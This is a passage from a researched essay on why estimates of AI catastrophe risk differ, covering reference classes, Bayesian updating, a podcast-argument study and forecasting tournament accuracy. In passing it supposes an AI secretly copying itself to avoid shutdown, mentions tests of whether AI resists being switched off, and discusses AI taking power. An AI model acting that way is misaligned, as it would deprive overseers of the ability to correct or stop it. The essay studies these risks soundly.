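Critics call this exercise "reference-class tennis" because each side can keep answering with new cases. Freitas-Groff partly agrees but thinks the results still show which comparison a person needs to rely on to get a high or low estimate. Most of the reference classes don't support a probability of doom above one half. People who think catastrophe is nearly certain therefore need strong arguments specific to AI, while those who put it below one in 10,000 have to explain why nearly all the weight should go to cases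 like asteroids.

In the exercise, the estimated chance that AI takes power is also much larger than the chance that it kills everyone. Estimates of the share of humanity's present resources that AI would come to control range from 5% to 60%.

The strongest defence of people who listen carefully to their opponents but hardly change their estimates is that the two sides have different starting points. That defence doesn't cover someone who has never considered the other side's comparison, or who switches reference class whenever they dislike the result.

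### Is it wise to distrust a clever argument?

Some people don't accept an argument's conclusion even when they can't find a flaw in the argument. Scott Alexander defends this habit in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). The essay begins with a friend in business who complained that he couldn't find recruits with the basic skill of believing arguments, that is, of accepting a valid argument's conclusion even if they dislike it. Alexander thinks most people are better off without this skill.

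He had learned this from reading Immanuel Velikovsky, whose books rewrote ancient history. Velikovsky's case seemed obviously right to him. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed just as obviously right, and then the replies to the rebuttals, which convinced him that Velikovsky was right after all. He concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in that field, and that he should go along with the historians.

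By Bayes' rule, a convincing argument should barely change the estimate of a reader who is convinced almost as often by arguments for false claims as by arguments for true ones. Suppose a reader is convinced by 95% of expert-level arguments for true claims and 90% of those for false claims. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so a convincing argument should raise this reader's estimate that a claim is true from 1% to only about 1.05%. For a specialist who is convinced by 90% of the arguments for true claims and 30% of those for false ones, the ratio is 3, and the estimate should rise from 1% to about 3%.

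The policy also blocks arguments that are surprising but correct. If everybody followed it, no new idea would ever become the consensus. Alexander applies it mainly to elaborate arguments in fields he knows little about, and trusts his own reasoning elsewhere. The policy therefore suits someone who hears one talk on AI better than it suits a forecaster who has spent 80 hours on the subject or a researcher whose job is to judge such claims.

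The policy also doesn't lead to a very low estimate of AI risk. Alexander deferred to the historians, so someone doing the same here would defer to the relevant specialists. The median AI researcher in the AI Impacts surveys says 5%. Someone who prefers to follow superforecasters would use the tournament's 0.38%, which is still above the median sceptic's 0.12%. Distrust of clever arguments is a good reason to ignore a speaker, but it doesn't support an estimate below nearly every group's median.

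### Waiting to see it

Other people say they will worry when an AI system does something frightening, or when more experts are alarmed. In the 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith argues that many of them should worry already.

His main example was GPT-6, then only an imagined future model. Suppose that a person sees an 80% chance that it will be "scary smart". If it is, they will put the risk of catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Their estimate today should be

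0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

But if asked today, while the danger still feels remote, the person may well say 10%. Carlsmith compares this to young men who leave for war among flags and smiling relatives. They know that trenches are horrible, but they don't feel it until they get there. OpenAI has since released models in the GPT-6 series, so anyone who wrote down their conditional estimates in 2023 can check whether they kept to them.

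By the martingale rule, a person should see at most a 1-in-*x* chance that their estimate will ever grow *x* times larger. The philosopher David Thorstad once put the risk at 0.00002%, or one in five million. Someone with that estimate should see at most a 1-in-10,000 chance of ever encountering evidence that would raise it to 0.2%. Thorstad has since called even that number too high, and he doubts that estimating AI risk makes methodological sense. Likewise, someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe should see at most a 1% chance of their estimate ever falling to 99%.

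Someone can wait for a demonstration without being inconsistent. A sceptic might put the risk at 1% but raise it to 10% if an AI system secretly copied itself to avoid being shut down. If the sceptic gives this a 5% chance of happening, it contributes 0.05 × 10%, or half a percentage point, which is consistent with an estimate of 1%. If the sceptic gives it an even chance, it contributes five points, so 1% is far too low. The charge of inconsistency therefore applies to people who already expect the demonstration they are asking for.

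People who expect to become more worried about AI should raise their estimates now only if they trust their later judgement. People who are afraid of flying know they will think a crash more likely once they are on board, but they shouldn't raise their estimate beforehand. Carlsmith generally trusts his future self more on AI because he will have seen more by then, but he calls this a judgement call. Katja Grace suggested to him that people may keep only part of the evidence in mind at once, so their estimates swing as their attention shifts. If so, a higher estimate made later in alarm may be no more accurate than the earlier one.

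A person can also reasonably expect to become *slightly* more worried. Carlsmith borrows an example from Grace, about a boat on a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is a waterfall, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, they will see a sign after one mile. They will probably see no sign, and their risk will then rise to 10%. They can expect this rise without being inconsistent, because it is balanced by a 20% chance that the risk drops to zero.

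People who think that very powerful AI is likely, but probably safe, are in a similar position to the passengers. Their estimates of catastrophic risk should rise slightly as the arrival of such AI becomes more certain. But if they were already 80% sure that it would arrive, becoming certain of this alone can raise their estimate only by a quarter, which would take it from 8% to 10%, not to 50%.

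Carlsmith had made this mistake himself. He put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance that the dangerous kind of AI would exist by then at 65%, which implied a risk of only about 8% if it did exist. When he imagined facing machines that outperformed humans in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% risk would justify, and he soon more than doubled his estimate. He advises people in this position to admit that they were wrong, since keeping an estimate low to stay consistent only prolongs the error.

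### Loyalty, careers and values

Both sides have motives for not changing their minds. People who build AI would find it painful to conclude that their work is dangerous, as Bengio says of himself, and people who work on preventing catastrophe would find it awkward to conclude that there is little to prevent. Carlsmith writes that the friends and colleagues he talks to most about AI risk are "*heavily* selected" for being concerned about it, and that he expects this to distort his judgement in ways he can't fully correct. He thinks embarrassment, status and group loyalty do more than respect for past estimates to stop people changing their minds quickly enough.

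A person's motives are hard to infer from where they work. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Carlsmith announced that he was moving from a funder of research on AI risk to a company that builds advanced AI, where he would help design the character of its model Claude. He acknowledged that holding shares in the company could distort his incentives. A critic could say that his old job rewarded worry and his new one rewards reassurance, but we can't tell from either incentive whether his six probabilities were right.

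Another possibility is that the two sides want different things, which would make arguments about how AI works irrelevant. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) looked for the source of the disagreement in the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-running interview show. They first posted the study in December 2025, and the September 2026 version covers 493 episodes.

The researchers used several language models to break down what guests had said into conclusions and the premises behind them. Each premise was about present facts, forecasts, causes, definitions or values. The guests had drawn 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic and 106 pessimistic. The models compared each optimistic argument with every pessimistic one by a different guest, and classified the conclusions as contradictory in 7,526 of 9,182 pairs. The next step was to find the root disagreements,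 those that would remain even if the two guests settled everything else.

| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements are about causes and forecasts. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree over how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from its failures. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with people's own AI assistants blocking attacks by hostile ones as a filter blocks spam. Yampolskiy thinks that controlling a superintelligence forever is impossible and that humanity gets no second chance if control fails. Koçak and colleagues sum up the wider dispute as one between design and emergence. Optimists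 think AI's makers can shape and anticipate it, while pessimists see unforeseen abilities and failures emerging.

The guests on one podcast aren't a fair sample of either side, and most of the pairs never debated each other. Because people often leave their values unstated, the models had to infer 42.5% of the value premises from the rest of what a guest said, and they may have missed some conflicts. But the same method found a larger role for values in a small sample of discussions about AI companions, where value conflicts made up a third of the disagreements. Human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. This supports the models' reading of what guests said more than their later judgement about which disagreements were the root ones.

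Koçak and colleagues studied what people said and made no claim about why. A person may believe that AI will be easy to control because of the evidence, or because everyone at work believes it. The study therefore counts against a clash of values as the main cause of the disagreement, but not against group loyalty. In the 2023 project, each side would have responded most to people it already trusted, which is compatible with loyalty. The tournament's organisers suspected that participants had mostly looked for support for their existing views, a fault that worried and sceptical people would share.

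If the disagreement is about causes and forecasts, better evidence could reduce it. Researchers can test whether AI systems resist being switched off, and whether safety methods that work on weak systems still work on stronger ones. Koçak and colleagues warn that the dispute may instead become one about identity and values, in which case even good experiments would change few minds.

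## Does short-run accuracy show whose estimate to trust?

Short-run accuracy gives some reason to prefer AI experts' forecasts of how fast AI will improve, but so far it gives almost no reason to prefer anyone's estimate of extinction risk. The Forecasting Research Institute described the tournament's two groups as having "distinctive claims to knowledge about humanity's future". The experts' claim rests on knowing the subject, and the superforecasters' on a record of accurate forecasts. Nobody can score forecasts about 2100 yet, but participants also forecast the next few years, and some of those questions have now resolved.

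### The first 38 results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. These covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. Superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Only 0.18 standard deviations separated the most accurate group of participants from the least accurate, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, level with roughly the bottom 3% of participants.

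Individual participants still failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, which favors both rules. The no-change rule also implies that AI won't cause human extinction by 2100, and no one would be alive to see that prediction fail. Accuracy on questions where little changes is therefore poor evidence that someone would foresee a rare disaster.

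The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend. Pooling forecasts cancels errors that differ from person to person, but it can't remove an error that nearly everyone shares, and both groups underestimated AI progress.

### How much better were the experts on AI?

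Four of the resolved questions asked how well AI systems would do on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome.

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
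| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

The last column contains likelihood ratios, but they bear on which group understood AI progress better, not on whether catastrophe is coming. If the four results were independent, we could multiply them:

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

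Someone who at first thought the two groups equally likely to have the more accurate view of AI progress would then be 98.5% sure that the experts had it.

The results are far from independent, though. All four tests measure much the same abilities, and a forecaster who underestimated language models in general would have been wrong on every one. If the four are nearly a single event, the combined ratio is only between 2 and 4. At 3 to 1, the same person would be 75% sure. The right ratio is probably closer to 3 to 1 than to 65 to 1, since it's hard to imagine AI winning gold at the Olympiad but scoring below everyone's forecasts on MATH.

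Favouring the experts by even 65 to 1 would less than double an estimate of extinction risk that started by weighting the two groups equally. With equal weights, the groups' final medians for AI extinction, 3% for the experts and 0.38% for the other group, average to 1.7%. Weighting the experts 3 to 1 raises the average to 2.3%, and weighting them 65 to 1 raises it to just under 3%. These shifts also assume that whoever is better at predicting test scores is equally better at predicting extinction, which is in doubt.

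The experts didn't do well in absolute terms either. A forecaster who gave each of the four outcomes a 50% chance would have beaten them by about 31 to 1, again generously assuming independence.

### Informed, or just optimistic about technology?

On the climate questions, by contrast, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

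These experts worked on climate, so their mistakes aren't direct evidence against the AI experts. But in both fields the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate when progress was fast and less accurate when it was slow. If people tend to be optimistic about progress in their own field, that would explain all six results without assuming that the AI experts had special knowledge. Selection could easily produce that tendency, since people rarely make a career of a technology they expect to fail.

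An earlier contest gives the AI researchers a better defence. Between 2021 and 2023, Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI test scores. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, and that the superforecasters, who competed through the forecasting company Hypermind, did so by the most. Steinhardt himself and the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did best. By the second year the machine-learning researchers had improved, while the superforecasters still underestimated progress. People who were merely optimistic by temperament wouldn't have improved like that, so the researchers seem to have learned from their mistakes faster. But this contest also included MATH, so its results aren't wholly separate evidence from the tournament's.

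### Who has been right since?

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and reached a similar ranking. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd suggests that anyone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

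Several of the forecasts come from the LEAP panel. In the table, an AI system's time horizon is the length of software task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a test of difficult programming.

| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | Median expert: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
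| Longest time horizon by the end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |

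The last forecast comes from the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, which was finally published in September 2026. Todd reports that in the same month AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, though formal validation could take several years. LEAP's experts had been closer but still cautious. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of the problems, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%, and calls that estimate "woefully off".

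Some of these misses were smaller than they look. The programming result in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* was 33% because OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved five of 15 problems, but a reader pointed out that earlier models had already solved three of the 15 between them. The gap between superforecasters and experts is also usually much smaller than the error they share. On most LEAP questions the two groups expect similar progress, and on time horizons the superforecasters were very slightly ahead. Todd's ranking of the groups is therefore less secure than the finding that nearly all of them expected slower progress than occurred.

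Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and so isn't a neutral scorer. The review covers a handful of subjects, mostly ones where AI did well, and applies no formal scoring rule across the groups. But Todd reports personal misses in detail and notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. One useful explanation offered for the misses is that people who had seen a test score rise from 2% to 4% expected a later rise from 10% to 12%, when a steadily doubling score would go from 10% to 20%.

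Two cases offer some support for the idea that the people who worry most about AI have also been the best at predicting it. One is *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by some of the most worried forecasters, in which AI systems take over AI research and progress becomes explosive. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they estimate that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in their scenario. Todd counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts.

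The other is a survey in which 421 people predicted how AI would develop during 2025. Epoch AI scored their forecasts in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The organisers recruited mainly through a newsletter and social media, and three-quarters of respondents saw more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as extinction. The median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Respondents were also nearly right about open-ended machine-learning tasks, but they somewhat overestimated AI's performance at repairing software and underestimated it at using a computer and at cybersecurity.

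A survey with so few sceptics can't show that worried people forecast better than unworried ones. The closest comparison it allows is between people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but a difference of that size would arise by chance about 39% of the time.

### Why accuracy didn't predict worry

The tournament allows a more direct test, because the same people forecast both the near-term questions and the risks by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

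Superforecasters weren't more accurate than the experts on these questions, and within the tournament the more accurate forecasters weren't noticeably less worried. This removes what seemed the best reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.38% to the experts' 3%. The second finding also weakens the case for the tournament's reciprocal scores. The people who did best on those scores gave lower estimates of risk, but if the scores had picked out people with better judgement about the world, we might expect the people who best predicted real events to give lower estimates too.

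The test could easily have missed a real connection between forecasting skill and judgment of AI risk, so it doesn't rule one out.

One reason is that only a few of the 38 questions were about AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people who are good at forecasting AI do give lower risk estimates, with a correlation of −0.4. Suppose also that the overall accuracy score, which depends mostly on things like hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, has a correlation of only 0.3 with skill at forecasting AI. If nothing else connects the score with worry, the correlation we should expect to see is

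−0.4 × 0.3 = −0.12

Even with all 169 participants, a correlation has to be about 0.15 away from zero to be statistically significant by the usual standard, so the analysis could have missed a real but weaker relationship.

The participants also differed too little in skill for a comparison of their accuracy to show much. Nearly all were proven forecasters or specialists. Similarly, height does little to predict who scores most among professional basketball players, though it matters a great deal in the general population. Adding the public, who were much less accurate, would widen the range but wouldn't help much, because their estimates varied so much with how the institute asked. Their median for AI extinction was 2% when asked one way and one in 30 million when asked another.

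A score based only on AI questions might better show whose estimate to trust, but so far it would be based on four closely related results. A person can get all four right by holding one correct belief about language models.

### Does faster progress mean more danger?

A more specific argument supports raising the low estimates. Many superforecasters thought AI catastrophe unlikely partly because they expected AI to advance slowly, but it has advanced faster than they expected. LEAP's experts put the risk of AI catastrophe by 2100 five times higher under rapid progress than under slow progress. So someone whose low estimate in 2022 depended on slow progress should raise it now.

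The argument is sound within limits, which the tournament's figures help to estimate. Hadshar reports that in a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters' median chance of AGI by 2070 was 13%. Their median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225%, rising to 1% if AGI arrived by 2070. Combining medians gives only a rough guide, but the AGI scenarios would contribute 0.13 × 1%, or 0.13%. The remaining 0.095% would come from the other 87% of cases, which implies a risk of about 0.11% without AGI by 2070.

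Now suppose that the events of the past four years had persuaded the same people that AGI by 2070 was 60% likely. Their estimate of the risk should become

0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 0.11% = 0.64%

That is nearly three times their earlier figure, but only a third of the 2% that the AI experts gave in the same survey. If they were certain of AGI, their estimate would rise to 1%.

The experts in that survey gave AGI by 2070 a median probability of 20%, not much higher than the superforecasters' 13%. Using 20% in the superforecasters' calculation would raise their risk estimate only from 0.225% to 0.29%. On these figures, nearly all of the ninefold gap in risk estimates came from disagreement about how dangerous AGI would be, rather than whether it would arrive by 2070.

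The worried side can fairly reply that the 1% is for AGI arriving at any time up to 2070. If it arrives around 2030, there will be 40 more years before 2100 in which something can go wrong than if it arrived in 2070, and much less time to prepare. The superforecasters gave a 3% chance of extinction by 2200, also assuming AGI by 2070, so a very early arrival might reasonably raise their figure for 2100 above 1%. How far depends on how dangerous they think AGI is, and no one has tested the accuracy of that judgement.

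A general objection to judging risk estimates by short-run accuracy is that predicting what AI can do and predicting what harm it will cause are different skills. Capability forecasters mostly extend a curve that gains a new data point every few months. Someone forecasting extinction has no such curve and must judge whether AI systems will pursue goals of their own, whether safety methods will hold, how governments will respond to warnings, and whether an accident could spread to all of humanity.

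The 2025 survey suggests that people who forecast AI benchmarks well can be less accurate about AI's effects, even within a single year. The respondents who did so well on FrontierMath predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have a combined revenue of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological advance as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. Respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the right answer. Between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it on the five benchmarks, but only 58% did on revenue.

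The median respondent saw a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating from "medium" to "high" for the risk that its models could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI did raise it. Many respondents had doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help. The group was far more worried than most, but it underestimated one of the few near-term dangers on which anyone has scored its forecasts. It also overestimated public concern, which many people count on to produce regulation. Two questions can't establish a pattern, but neither error supports the suspicion that worried people exaggerate every danger.

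Superforecasters have started to expect a larger effect from AI without becoming pessimistic about it. LEAP asked the same people in mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026 how large an effect AI would have on society by 2040, using a ten-point scale on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters and from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts, and hardly changed among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median superforecaster now expects AI to manage eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years before the median expert does. Yet 70% of superforecasters expect AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts.

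Those answers show that people can accept fast progress without accepting the worried side's view of where it leads. They don't show what superforecasters now think about extinction, because someone can expect a good outcome overall and still see a serious chance of catastrophe.

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Scott Alexander (2026) raises the same difficulty about AI forecasting systems, which now match or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions. He argues that researchers need to learn how their accuracy declines on unusual questions, such as conditional ones. Almost every serious question about AI catastrophe is conditional on something, so a good answer would also help in judging human forecasters.

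### What will 2030 settle?

The next large batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1 (99 to 91), because both groups thought it unlikely. The question also depends on one man's opinion, and the experts' 9% comes from just five people.

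Estimates from so few people can be unrepresentative. The tournament's estimate of a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100 also came from just five AI experts. When 23 AI experts answered the same question after the tournament, their median was 5%, close to the superforecasters' 3%.

The superforecasters and experts also estimated when developers will build an advanced AI system that can pass a two-hour Turing test against hostile questioners, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn an old Atari game, *Montezuma's Revenge*. The superforecasters' 90% range began in 2035 and the experts' in 2029, so an arrival in 2030 would fall inside only the experts' range. The system could also arrive late simply because no developer tried to teach a leading model the Atari game.

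Questions about American spending on computer research, the software industry's share of the economy, and the number of people employed in rich countries will show who understood how AI's abilities turn into effects on the world. Predicting these effects is closer to forecasting harm than predicting a mathematics score is. Climate questions, including hydrogen prices and carbon capture again, will help show whether specialists are always too hopeful about their own field. The question about deadly public health emergencies won't separate the groups, because both predicted about two.

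Forecasts of catastrophe itself will be almost useless for showing whose estimate to trust. If one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 1%, another puts it at 0.01%, and no catastrophe occurs by then, the outcome will favour the second estimate by a likelihood ratio of 0.9999 to 0.99, or about 1.01 to 1.

The institute also plans to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about long-term risk. A more useful test would need questions that can be settled within a few years, about smaller harms on which the worried and the sceptical disagree. LEAP's question about smaller AI disasters covers the right subject, but it runs until 2050, and the two groups gave similar probabilities of 70% and 62%. Either outcome would be less than 1.3 times as likely under one group's forecast as under the other's, so it would be only weak evidence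 about which group to trust.
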